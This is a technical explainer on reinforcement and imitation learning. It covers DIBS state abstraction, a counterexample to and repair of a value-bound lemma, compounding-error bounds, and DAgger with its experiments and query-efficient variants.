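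Abel and colleagues ran DIBS 500 times, with β ranging from 0 to 4. At β = 0 the algorithm put the whole grid in one group, and the resulting policy's value was about 0.45 lower than the expert's. This is a large loss, since no policy can earn more than 1 in this task. With only one group, the policy has to behave the same way everywhere. DIBS gives it the expert's average behaviour, so it drifts randomly towards the goal and often runs into walls.

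Two groups were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's, because the route from the bottom left to the top right consists mostly of moves up and to the right. From β = 1 onwards, the group policy had almost the same value as the expert's. Some policies did slightly better because the expert wastes some of its moves, although the stand-in objective doesn't reward improving on the expert.

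Abel and colleagues also tested a version that can assign a state to several groups with different probabilities. Its policies barely improved until β reached 1, then caught up. The researchers suspected that the space of probabilistic groupings is much harder to search.

They show three groupings in detail, with 4 groups at β = 1, 5 at β = 2 and 9 at β = 20. (The 2019 caption gives β as 2, 20 and 200, but the panel labels, the text and the thesis agree on the smaller numbers.) All three solve the task about equally well. The four groups at β = 1 correspond roughly to the expert's four moves, so DIBS came close to the grouping by action that its designers had rejected.

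The nine groups seem inconsistent with the algorithm as printed. An expert that has one preferred move per cell and otherwise moves at random has at most four different sets of action probabilities in this grid. DIBS never separates states with identical probabilities, so it should leave at most four groups at any β. Either the expert varied more than described, perhaps by dividing its choice between equally good moves, or the code differed from the printed steps. This discrepancy does not affect the main result, that a handful of groups can support a good policy, but it makes the number of groups at high β difficult to interpret.

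### Breakout and four goal positions

The Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, has too many states for a table with a row for each, so Abel and colleagues used neural networks instead. A state consisted of four consecutive screens. One network compressed it into a random code of 25 numbers, and another turned the code into action probabilities. The networks were based on the variational autoencoder, a standard design for learning compact codes, but they learned to reproduce the expert's action probabilities instead of the original image. Training minimised an upper bound on the bottleneck objective over 2,000 episodes, in which the expert, itself a trained network, played the game.

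As in Four Rooms, a higher β brought performance closer to the expert's, but the learner levelled off below it. The researchers suspected that a code of 25 numbers was too small. They also trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the code. At β = 2048 the redrawn screens showed the position of the paddle and the shape of the remaining bricks, while at β = 2 they were much poorer. Abel warns that such pictures are ambiguous, since a detail may appear only because it is easy to redraw.

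In the other extension, Abel and colleagues looked for one grouping that would serve several tasks. They ran DIBS separately on four versions of the grid, each with the goal in a different corner, and kept two cells together only if all four runs had grouped them. At β = 0 the result was a single group. At β = 1 it joined the top and bottom hallways, joined the left and right hallways, and merged large areas within rooms. At β = 10 the grid was compressed less, but some groups still made sense, such as one containing the cells above and below the left and right doorways, where moving up and down matters for all four goals.

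This method needs a separate expert policy for each goal, and its groups quickly become smaller. If each run produces four groups, there are 256 possible combinations, which is more than the number of cells in the grid. Abel and colleagues say they do not know what the ideal shared grouping would be or how close theirs comes to it.

### Learning with the groups

In these experiments, DIBS supplied a policy along with the groups. The 2019 paper left open whether the groups would help a learner that had to find its own policy, and Abel's thesis tested this with Q-learning. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every move. With an abstraction, it keeps one set of estimates per group, so it has far fewer to learn.

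Abel built groupings of Four Rooms with β at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, gave each to a Q-learner, and averaged the reward over 25 runs. After 100 episodes, the learner with the β = 1 grouping had done best. Performance dropped rapidly at lower values of β and was also worse at higher values. With 1,000 episodes, Q-learning without a grouping eventually overtook every learner that used one, although it learned less efficiently than the β = 1 learner.

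Abel's explanation is that plain Q-learning will eventually find the optimal policy, while a learner with groups can find only the best policy its groups allow. This is probably only part of the reason, since the groupings with β of at least 1 could express policies about as good as the expert's. Grouping also makes such a policy harder to find, because a group's estimate for "up" mixes cells near the goal with cells far from it, and the mixture changes as the learner's policy takes it to different cells.

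Two other experiments in the thesis show how badly learning with an abstraction can go. Abel ran R-Max, a learning algorithm that normally guarantees near-optimal behaviour, on a three-state problem, using an abstraction that merged states with almost equal optimal Q-values. The abstraction could represent a near-optimal policy, but R-Max came nowhere near one in 50 runs of 250 steps, and Abel shows that the task can be adjusted to make its performance arbitrarily bad. In a 15 by 15 version of Four Rooms, the intuitive grouping, with one group per room, severely impaired learning, while more cautious groupings, which merged only about a quarter of the states, made almost no difference.

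An abstraction that can represent the expert's policy is therefore not necessarily a good one to learn with. The expert's choices show which distinctions matter once the right moves are known, but a learner may need others to find those moves. The problem grows when the task changes. If the goal moves from the top right corner to the bottom right, cells grouped together because the expert went up in them may now need different moves. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) argues that the 2019 method's abstract model can represent the policies it was trained on but cannot support planning for new ones. It proposes using an information bottleneck to find approximate bisimulations instead. A bisimulation groups two states only if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to the same groups with the same probabilities.

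### Compression without an expert

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, keeps the trade-off between compression and distortion but removes the expert. His distortion compares the consequences of actions. Two state-action pairs are close if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar places:

d((s,a), (s′,a′)) = |r(s,a) − r(s′,a′)| + γ · W(P(·|s,a), P(·|s′,a′)).

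Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The distance between next states is given by d itself, so the formula accounts for long-term consequences. DIBS gives more weight to states the expert visits often. In Rosas's experiments, all state-action pairs count equally, so the method also accounts for states a good player would avoid. But the method requires the rewards and transition probabilities, which DIBS does not use once it has the expert's policy and state distribution.

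Rosas also compresses actions, so moves with different names can count as the same if they do the same job. For example, a person walking steps forward by moving the right or left leg, whichever isn't planted. Grouping states alone cannot express that these two moves are the same action.

The most distinctive addition is a rule for changing the grouping during learning. Rosas proves that the error in the learner's value estimates is at most 1/(1−γ) times the sum of a learning error and an abstraction error. The learning error measures how far the learner is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the real one. While the learning error is large, a finer grouping would help little. Once it has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, more practice on the same grouping is mostly wasted, so the algorithm raises β to get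 a finer one. Abel's Q-learning results show the need for such a rule, since the grouping that was best after 100 episodes was a handicap by 1,000.

Rosas tested the method on a version of Four Rooms with 104 cells and four possible goals. The state includes the goal, so a single problem covers all four goals, with 416 states and 1,664 state-action pairs. Exact bisimulation could not merge any states. The adaptive method reached the optimal policy while keeping about 32% of the full problem's size, measured by the information in its code. It kept 37% of the state detail, equivalent to about 153 states, and 86% of the action detail. In a taxi task with pick-ups and drop-offs, it kept 67% of the state detail but only 24% of the action detail, since most actions there are useful only in particular places.

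These results come from planning with a known model, so they do not show how well the method would work for a learner that has to explore. The switching rule in the experiments also used the average distortion, while the theorem concerns the worst case. With equal weights, the worst case can be as large as the average multiplied by the number of states. As a next step, Rosas suggests estimating both errors from a learner's own experience.

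## Why agreement on the expert's states can mislead

DIBS groups states by the expert's action probabilities and never uses rewards. Abel and colleagues connect this grouping to performance through a lemma that is false as stated. According to the lemma, if a policy's action probabilities are close to the expert's, on average over a fixed distribution of states, then its value is close too. A two-state problem is a counterexample, and the correct bound is weaker by a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ).

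### A two-state test

The lemma concerns any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and any fixed distribution p over states. Suppose that the KL divergence from π₁ to π₂, averaged over p, is at most k. The lemma's conclusion is that the average of V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s) over p is at most

√(2k) · VMax,

where VMax is the highest possible value, RMax/(1−γ), and RMax is the highest reward. For DIBS, π₁ is the expert's policy, π₂ is the group policy and p is the expert's state distribution. Abel repeats the lemma and its proof in the thesis, and notes that the bound is empty once k reaches 1/2. At that point √(2k) is 1, and no policy can lose more than VMax if rewards are never negative.

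Suppose a problem has a rewarding state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a dead end, which gives 0 and has no way out. The discount factor is 0.99. In the rewarding state, a policy can stay or move to the dead end. The expert always stays, so its value is 1/(1−0.99) = 100. The learner moves to the dead end with probability 0.01 at each step, so its value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, which gives V = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.25. The learner loses 49.75, about half of the expert's value.

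The expert never leaves the rewarding state, so its state distribution puts all the weight there. The divergence k in that state is ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01005, so the lemma bounds the loss at √0.0201 × 100 ≈ 14.2. The real loss is three and a half times as large. Natural logarithms give the tightest bound. In bits, the unit of Abel's chapter, k is 0.0145 and the bound is 17.0, still far below the real loss.

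The error is easy to miss because it doesn't show in short tasks. With γ = 0.9, the same learner loses 0.83 out of 10, which is within the lemma's bound of 1.42. In long tasks, the loss can exceed the bound by any factor. With γ = 0.9999 and a 0.0001 chance of leaving, the learner again loses half of the expert's value, but the lemma's bound is only 1.4% of that value.

### Where the proof goes wrong

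Write L(s) for the learner's loss in state s, V^E(s) − V^π(s), where E stands for the expert and π for the learner. The loss in one state is related to the loss in the next by

L(s) = Σ_a (π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)) · Q^π(s, a) + γ · E[L(s′)],

where s′ is the state that the expert's action leads to. The sum over actions is the cost of choosing differently now. The other term is the loss still to come, and it counts in full even if the two policies agree in s.

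The printed proof, which Abel and colleagues give in a supplement to the 2019 paper, starts from a different inequality:

L(s) ≤ Σ_a |π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)| · (R(s, a) + γ · E|L(s′)|).

In this bound, the difference between the policies multiplies the later loss as well. The later loss therefore contributes little where the policies nearly agree and nothing where they agree exactly, even if they choose differently one step later.

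In the two-state problem, the policies differ by 0.01 for each action. The printed inequality therefore limits the loss to 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 × 49.75) for staying plus 0.01 × 1 for leaving, or about 0.51. In the correct relation, the current choice adds 0.497 to the loss and 0.99 × 49.75 = 49.25 carries over from the next step, for a total of 49.75. The remaining steps of the printed proof are sound, but they only loosen the 0.51 limit, first to 2 and then to 14.2.

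### The repaired bound

Applying the correct relation to s′, then to the state after that, and so on, gives an exact formula for the loss:

V(π_E) − V(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E_{s∼ρ_E}[ Σ_a (π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)) · Q^π(s, a) ].

Here V(π) is the value averaged over starting states, and ρ_E is the expert's state distribution, scaled to sum to 1. This is the performance difference lemma. In the two-state problem, it gives the correct value, 100 × 0.497 = 49.75.

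A bound follows in three steps, if rewards are never negative:

1. In each state, the sum over actions is at most VMax times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities.
2. The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality.
3. An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

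The result is

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ √(k/2) · VMax/(1−γ).

Apart from a factor of 2, this is the original bound multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Since VMax already contains a factor of 1/(1−γ), the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, which appeared later in 2019 than the DIBS paper, gives a version of the bound in terms of total variation. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives exactly the bound above, written with the factor 1/(1−γ) + γ/(1−γ)², which simplifies to 1/(1−γ)². *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) proves a version with a larger constant, partly because it allows negative rewards.

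If the expert is deterministic, the bound doesn't need the square root. The total variation distance in a state is then the learner's probability of choosing an action other than the expert's. This probability is at most the divergence, so the loss is at most k · VMax/(1−γ). The table compares the bounds for the two-state problem with γ = 0.99.

| Learner's chance of leaving | Actual loss | Original lemma | Repaired bound | Repaired bound, deterministic expert |
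|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 70.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 9.01 | 4.47 | 224 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 49.75 | 14.2 | 709 | 100.5 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 45.9 | 2,295 | 1,054 |

No loss here can exceed 100, so a bound above 100 adds no information. With the square root, the repaired bound falls below 100 only when k is below 2(1−γ)², or 0.0002. The deterministic version is almost exact when mistakes are rare, so no better proof could remove the extra factor of the horizon.

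Xu and colleagues make the same point with a problem in which only one decision matters. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other to a state that gives −1 per step forever. The expert takes the good action with probability 0.9 and the learner with probability 0.85. With γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 79.2 and the learner's is 69.3, so the learner loses an eighth of the expert's value. Yet the starting state makes up only 1% of the expert's state distribution, and actions in the other states don't affect the reward. The divergence between the two policies, averaged over the expert's states, is about 0.0001.

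The original lemma averages the loss over the distribution p instead of over starting states. If p is the expert's state distribution, as it is for DIBS, the repair still works, with √k in place of √(k/2). This distribution gives later states more weight, which raises the bound by a factor of at most √(1+γ).

For some other choices of p, the lemma fails whatever factor multiplies its bound. Suppose an entrance state leads only to the rewarding state, and p puts all its weight on the entrance. The two policies agree there, so k is 0 and the bound on the loss is 0. But a learner that starts at the entrance loses 0.99 × 49.75 ≈ 49.25.

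### What survives of the main theorem

The main theorem of the DIBS paper combines this lemma with the inequality that relates entropy to the number of groups. In the proof, the bound on the objective J is

H/(δ log₂(1/δ)) + β · √(2k) · VMax,

where H is the entropy of the groups and δ is the threshold below which a group doesn't count. The repair divides the second term by 1−γ. The 2019 theorem claims only that some function of the stand-in objective is an upper bound on J, and this remains true, given the correction for a single group. A policy over the groups that matches the expert exactly still loses nothing, and pushing the divergence towards zero still pushes the loss towards zero.

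To guarantee the same loss as before, the divergence has to be smaller by a factor of (1−γ)², which is 10,000 times smaller when γ = 0.99. DIBS weighs the divergence against the entropy using a coefficient β, and its objective doesn't account for the horizon, so the same β gives a much weaker guarantee in a long task than in a short one.

The thesis also states the theorem in a stronger form than its proof supports. The second term in the statement is 2 · VMax · β · k, which is proportional to k, while the proof ends with √(2k). The printed term is smaller when k is below 1/2. In the two-state problem with β = 1, the printed term allows a loss of about 2.

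The printed term would still be wrong if it were multiplied by the missing factor of 1/(1−γ). Suppose that at every step the expert chooses by a fair coin toss between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0, and the learner picks the rewarded action 49.9% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the learner's value is 0.1 below the expert's value of 50, but the printed term allows a gap of only 0.04, even with the extra factor. This matters for DIBS because its expert in Four Rooms also makes some random moves.

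The Four Rooms results don't depend on the lemma, because the researchers compared the values of the policies directly. A second form of the performance difference lemma suggests why agreement with the expert worked so well there. It averages over the learner's states, ρ_π, and uses the expert's Q-values:

V(π_E) − V(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E_{s∼ρ_π}[ V^E(s) − Σ_a π(a|s) · Q^E(s, a) ].

The difference inside the brackets is the value lost when the learner chooses one action and the expert takes over afterwards. The most that one wrong action can lose is called recoverability. In Four Rooms, the expert can make up for a wrong step in about two moves, which loses roughly 2% of the remaining value. In the two-state problem, a wrong step loses 99 out of 100. The learner spends 50.25% of its discounted time in the rewarding state and leaves on 1% of those steps, so the total loss is again 100 × 0.5025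 × 0.01 × 99 = 49.75.

### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

Discounting does not cause this effect. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, consider tasks that last T steps. They point out that researchers usually train imitation learners as if training and test examples came from the same distribution, although the learner's actions affect which states it encounters.

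*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the resulting bound. Suppose the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the expert's states. Over T steps, the learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake, and after a mistake it may incur a cost of 1 on every remaining step.

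The bound is tight. Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example has a learner whose total cost is

(1 − εT) · J(π*) + T²ε,

where J(π*) is the expert's total cost. One way to produce this cost is to let the learner disagree with the expert only at the first step, with probability εT. Averaged over T steps, the disagreement is ε. When it happens, the learner pays 1 on all T steps. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and an expert that never pays anything, the learner's average cost is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the cost would be 0.1.

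The same thing can happen without any physical environment. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Kääriäinen on predicting a sequence one item at a time. The program always sees the correct previous item in training, but in use it sees its own previous prediction, which may be wrong. By his formula, a program with a 1% error rate in training averages about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 items. The formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which one error makes all later predictions wrong until another error makes them right again.

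Disagreement with the expert can also be harmless. Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, describe an expert that chooses at random between two equally good actions in every state. A learner that always picks the same one disagrees with the expert half the time and loses nothing. They prove that, for any expert, a learner with error rate ε loses at most 2√ε · H² · RMax over H steps. For an expert close to optimal, they also prove a bound of 4ε · H³ · RMax plus the expert's distance from the optimum.

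The second bound shrinks faster as the error rate ε falls, and Syed and Schapire conclude that learning from a good expert takes fewer demonstrations. But this bound has an extra factor of H, so even for a perfect expert it is tighter than the first only when ε is below 1/(4H²), which is 0.000025 for a task of 100 steps.

### When the learner controls the environment

Abel and colleagues call the expert's control of the environment their core simplifying assumption. Without it, the state frequencies that DIBS uses as weights would change whenever the learner updated its policy, so DIBS would have to group states using a distribution that depends on the grouping.

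Abel's first step towards removing the assumption is a lemma that bounds the difference between two policies' state distributions. Suppose that, in every state, the absolute differences between the policies' action probabilities add up to at most Δ. Each step can add at most Δ to the difference between their state distributions, so after t steps the difference is at most tΔ. Averaging over t with discounted weights gives a total difference of at most Δγ/(1−γ).

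This lemma is correct but gives a very weak limit in the two-state problem, where Δ is 0.02. The limit is 1.98, and two distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure. The actual difference is 0.995, because the learner spends 49.75% of its discounted time in the dead end, where the expert never goes. Xu and colleagues prove a more useful version, which requires the policies to be close only on average over the expert's states.

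Abel derives a corollary from the drift lemma that two such policies differ in value by at most Δγ · VMax. In the two-state problem, this limit is 1.98, but the actual difference is 49.75. The corollary is missing a factor of 1/(1−γ), as the DIBS lemma is, though for a different reason. Its proof multiplies by 1−γ to turn discounted visits into probabilities, but never divides by 1−γ to turn the average reward back into a total. The correct limit is Δγ · VMax/(1−γ), which is 198 here.

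Abel also tried the idea in Four Rooms with a variant called agent-controlled DIBS, which runs DIBS to convergence several times. Each round uses the state distribution of the policy that the learner had at the start of that round. To Abel's surprise, the process always converged. In the thesis, the final policies had values similar to the expert's when β was above 2. In the 2019 supplement, which averages over 100 trials, the threshold was 1. Abel leaves a proof of convergence as an open question.

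Four Rooms is a favourable place to try this, because the expert's answers lead to the goal from every cell and the learner can undo its mistakes. In the two-state problem, a learner that begins by choosing at random between staying and leaving spends 2% of its discounted time in the state that gives reward. DIBS would then give that state a weight of 2%, though it is the only one where the choice matters.

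Grouping states adds another difficulty. The share of time that the learner spends in each state in a group changes with its policy, but these shares are fixed in a simplified problem built in advance. In an earlier chapter, Abel shows that a learner that groups states as it goes may therefore behave differently from one that learns in the simplified problem.

Ho and Ermon's method instead compares how often the learner and the expert take each action in each state, using the states that each of them reaches. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given mismatch between these frequencies, the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the two-state problem, the total variation distance between the two sets of frequencies is 0.5025. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 100 times this, or 50.25, and the actual loss is 49.75. Xu and colleagues caution that their result doesn't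 make such methods better overall, since the mismatch may be harder to reduce.

### A driver that predicts well and drives badly

Driving is a practical case where these two kinds of test give different results. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images, using recordings of his own driving. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a simplified version in a racing video game. A person drives round a course while the computer records each screen image and the steering angle. A program then uses linear regression to learn to predict the angle from the image.

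The program does well on recorded driving, but when it steers the car itself, it quickly leaves the road and fails three or four times per lap on average. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because the program's error on images held back from training is close to its error on the training images. The chapter also rules out the explanation that a linear rule is too simple for the task.

Every image in the recorded test comes from the person's drive. If the program steers slightly too far left on one image, the next image still shows the car where the person put it, so the mistake counts as one small error. On the road, the same error moves the car to the left, and the next image looks a little less like the training data. The program is then likely to steer worse and take the car further towards the edge. Few of the recorded images show a car about to leave the road, so the program has hardly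 any examples of how to steer back.

However much training data it had, the program still left the road several times per lap, because extra laps by a competent driver mostly add images of the middle of the road. Collecting images of every possible situation isn't realistic. There are too many, and a simple program might not be able to learn the right response to all of them. Pomerleau's remedies included generating artificial images and giving extra weight to difficult examples.

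According to the chapter, T in the T²ε bound can stand for how long the effects of one mistake last, rather than the number of decisions. A low prediction error may be enough on a wide, straight road, where a driver can correct a small steering error within a second or two, but the same steering error on a narrow bend can cause a crash.

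## DAgger: asking the expert in the states the learner reaches

The program in the racing game kept leaving the road because few of its training images showed how to steer back from the edge. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the program drive while a person also steers. The person's steering doesn't affect the car, but it records what they would have done. Ross and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2011 and proved that if the expert can recover from any single mistake with little loss in performance, the performance gap between learner and expert grows in proportion to the length of the task, rather than with its square as in the T²ε bound for copying.

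### The algorithm

In its simplest form, DAgger works as follows:

1. Let the expert perform the task, and record each state together with the expert's action.
2. Train a policy to predict the expert's action from the state.
3. Let this policy perform the task. In every state it reaches, ask the expert for an action and record the answer, but carry out the policy's own action.
4. Add the new labelled states to all the earlier ones.
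5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 3.
6. After N rounds, test all the policies and keep the best.

If the first policy drifts left on a bend, the next batch contains images from the left edge of the road, and the expert labels each one with a turn to the right. The second policy learns to recover there but may make mistakes somewhere else, and the following batch covers those states. Because the old data stays in the collection, the policy doesn't forget how to drive in the middle of the road.

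The learner can also share control with the expert in step 3. At each step of round i, the expert's action is used with probability β_i and the policy's own action otherwise. This helps early on, when policies make many mistakes and reach states that better policies never will. The average of β_i over all rounds must tend to zero as the number of rounds grows, because otherwise the expert would keep influencing which states are visited. With β_i = 0.5^(i−1), the expert chooses every action in round 1, half of them on average in round 2, and less than 1% from round 8 onwards.

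### Why one of the policies must do well on its own states

The proof treats training as a repeated game. In each round, a player chooses a policy before seeing a batch of labelled states, and is penalized wherever the policy disagrees with the labels. The player is called no-regret if, over many rounds, its average penalty comes close to that of the single policy that would have done best on all the batches together. Under suitable conditions, always choosing the policy that best fits the batches so far achieves this, and DAgger does so in step 5.

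In DAgger, each policy generates the batch that tests it, so its penalty measures how often it disagrees with the expert in the states it reaches. Let ε_N be the average disagreement of the best single policy across all N batches. Since DAgger is a no-regret algorithm, the average penalty of its N policies ends up close to ε_N. At least one of these policies does no worse than the average, so it disagrees with the expert at a rate of at most about ε_N in the states it reaches.

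The no-regret property holds for any sequence of batches, so the batches can depend on the policies. The argument does not show that the last policy is the good one, so step 6 tests them all. Picking one of the N policies at random gives the same guarantee on average.

The argument also requires the penalty to be strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and the penalty used to train a neural network usually isn't. ε_N may also be large. For example, a linear steering rule that fits good driving closely may fit much less well when it has to fit emergency recoveries too.

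### The guarantee and recoverability

Suppose a policy π disagrees with the expert at an average rate of ε over the states that π itself reaches in T steps. Let u be the recoverability, the most that one wrong action in such a state can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then π's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. As in the second form of the performance difference lemma, this excess is the sum of what each action adds when the expert takes over right after it. On average, π disagrees with the expert Tε times, and each disagreement adds at most u.

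Combining this with the no-regret argument gives DAgger's guarantee. After a number of rounds proportional to uT, up to logarithmic factors, one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + u · T · ε_N + a constant,

where J is the total cost over T steps and π* is the expert's policy.

The ε in the T²ε bound is an error rate on the expert's states, while ε_N is an error rate on the learner's states, which are often harder. Ignoring the constant, DAgger's bound is still lower if ε_N is less than T/u times ε. With T = 100 and u = 2, ε_N could be almost 50 times ε.

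*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small tasks to show how much depends on u. In a simplified version of the first, LOOP, there is a good state with no penalty and a bad state with a penalty of 1 per step. From either state, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. After a wrong action, the expert spends one step in the bad state before returning to the good one, so u is 1.

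The expert never enters the bad state, so recorded demonstrations contain no examples from that state. Suppose T is 100 and a learner trained on recordings chooses wrongly 1% of the time in the good state and always in the bad one. It then spends an average of 36.6 steps in the bad state. If it can query the expert there and reduce its error rate to 1% in both states, the average falls to 0.99, just within the bound uTε = 1.

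Unlike the first task, the second, CLIFF, has a bad state that the learner cannot leave, like the dead end in the two-state problem. A mistake at the first step leaves the learner there for the other 99 steps, so u is almost T and the guarantee is again of order T²ε. A learner that makes mistakes 1% of the time at the top of the cliff spends 36.6 steps at the bottom on average, whether or not it can query the expert, because the recordings already cover the top and no answer from the expert helps at the bottom.

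*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds a case between the two, in which recovery takes k steps. DAgger's bound there is kTε, while copying can still lose on the order of T²ε. Rajaraman and colleagues use tasks like CLIFF to prove that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, even if it can query a deterministic expert as it acts.

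Even when u is small, the learner must be able to match the expert's actions. In a simulated drone flight by Swamy and colleagues, the expert avoided trees by swerving to either side. DAgger learned the average of the two swerves, which is straight ahead, and the drone crashed into the first tree. More labels would not have changed the average. A variant that scored the learner on whether it got out of the tree's way, regardless of direction, flew through the forest.

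### Racing karts and Super Mario

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, where a steering error can send the kart over the edge. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

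The experiment compared DAgger with training on the person's own laps and with SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that builds up a random mixture of policies. Training on more of the person's laps did not improve the policy. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell off the track about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. At five labels a second, 15 laps come to about 50 minutes of steering. The theory requires far more rounds, on the order of a thousand for a lap of this length.

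In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a near-optimal planning program with access to the game's internal state, which let it simulate the exact consequences of its moves. The learner used 27,152 yes-or-no features of the screen and its recent actions to choose which of four buttons to press. Each method collected 5,000 labelled states per round for 20 rounds. The score was the average distance Mario travelled in a stage before he died, ran out of time or finished. The stages were randomly generated and about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

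DAgger scored 2,980 when the expert gave up control after the first round, and 3,030 with β_i = 0.5^(i−1). The researchers suggest this small difference arose because, without the expert's help, early policies left Mario stuck in one place and filled the data with nearly identical states. Learning was much slower with β_i = 0.9^(i−1). The expert was still making 13.5% of the decisions in round 20, so the data included many states the learner would not have reached alone.

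The learner trained only on the planner's play did much worse, and more data didn't help. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the data had no examples of Mario standing right up against one, and the learner often got stuck there. SMILe and SEARN, an older method that also trains on states the learner reaches, did better than this but worse than DAgger. The version of SEARN that replaced its whole policy in every round was unstable.

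In a third test, the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help predict the next letter. Ignoring the previous letter gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, reached 85.5%. DAgger's gain was small, perhaps because a wrong guess affects only a small part of the next input.

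Recent robot work shows a similar pattern of quick early gains. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, a robot that pulls objects out of clutter succeeded in 66.7% of attempts before DAgger, 87.1% after one round, 89.0% after two and 90.7% after three. The last two gains were too small to rule out chance, although each of those rounds needed about 27,000 new labels.

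### What the questions cost

In the games, falling off the track did no harm, and the expert in Mario was a program that could keep answering queries indefinitely. When a person teaches a real machine, the machine's mistakes can do damage and the person gets tired.

One problem is that people label badly when they are not in control. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) used DAgger to teach a drone to fly among trees. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right, but the drone did not respond to his joystick, so he had trouble judging how sharply to turn and often moved the joystick too far. He also had to react to whatever the drone did, so his corrections came late. The researchers added a line to his camera view that moved with the joystick, which gave him some of the missing feedback.

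*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) compared this kind of labelling with ordinary demonstrations, in a grid world and on a physical robot. It found that labels for the learner's states could give better results with simple models. With more expressive models and enough data, demonstrations could do about as well, and they are easier for people to give. Other results on when recorded demonstrations are enough do not depend on human error.

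DAgger can also be dangerous, because the learner has to reach a state before it can ask the expert about it. In the car experiment of *HG-DAgger*, a real car had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles with a safety driver on board. Without these precautions, the car would have had to come close to a real crash to gather the most useful labels. The danger is greatest in tasks like CLIFF, where DAgger's guarantee is also weakest.

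The human-gated method tested there deals with both problems by letting the person decide when to take over. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe, and the method records labels only while the person is driving. All the policies in the comparison started from 10,000 labels, and DAgger and the human-gated method each added at most 2,000 more per round for five rounds. In 5,000 samples of test driving, the policy trained only on demonstrations had 1 collision and left the road 6 times, DAgger's policy had 1 of each, and the human-gated policy had none. The researchers caution that this is too little driving to prove much. In their simulations, DAgger became less stable in later rounds, as the person had less control of the car, and they suspect that the labels got worse. The drawback of the human-gated method is that someone has to watch the car constantly and react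 quickly.

A program acting as the expert avoids this problem, but its answers may be slow to compute. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, the expert was an optimisation program that assigned patients to doctors. Letting it stop within 2% of the best solution roughly halved the computation and hardly affected the quality of the result. DAgger's repeated queries were worthwhile mainly when the expert was told in advance which patients would arrive. The learner did not have this information, so it had to learn how to act under uncertainty.

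### Asking fewer questions

DAgger queries the expert in every state the learner reaches, including thousands that are almost identical. CRSAIL, the method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), queries the expert only in states unlike those already labelled. It measures how new a state is by its distance to the fifth-nearest labelled state.

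Before training, the researchers run the initial policy without any labels and set a distance threshold. In two of their three tasks, they set it so that the initial policy would have asked about roughly 93% of the states it reached. After each episode, the learner asks only about states beyond the threshold. The threshold stays fixed while the labelled states accumulate, so the learner asks less and less. When they tried resetting it as the policy improved, the rate of questions stayed almost constant.

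CRSAIL was tested on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and hopping on one leg. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the number of queries a learner needed to reach 95% of the expert's reward, averaged over five sizes of starting dataset. It also gives the total number of queries CRSAIL made during training as a share of DAgger's total.

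| Task | DAgger, queries to reach expert level | CRSAIL, queries to reach expert level | CRSAIL's share of DAgger's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 2,322 | 252 | 3.4% |
| Pushing | 488 | 219 | 28.3% |
| Hopping | 3,714 | 2,338 | 36.7% |

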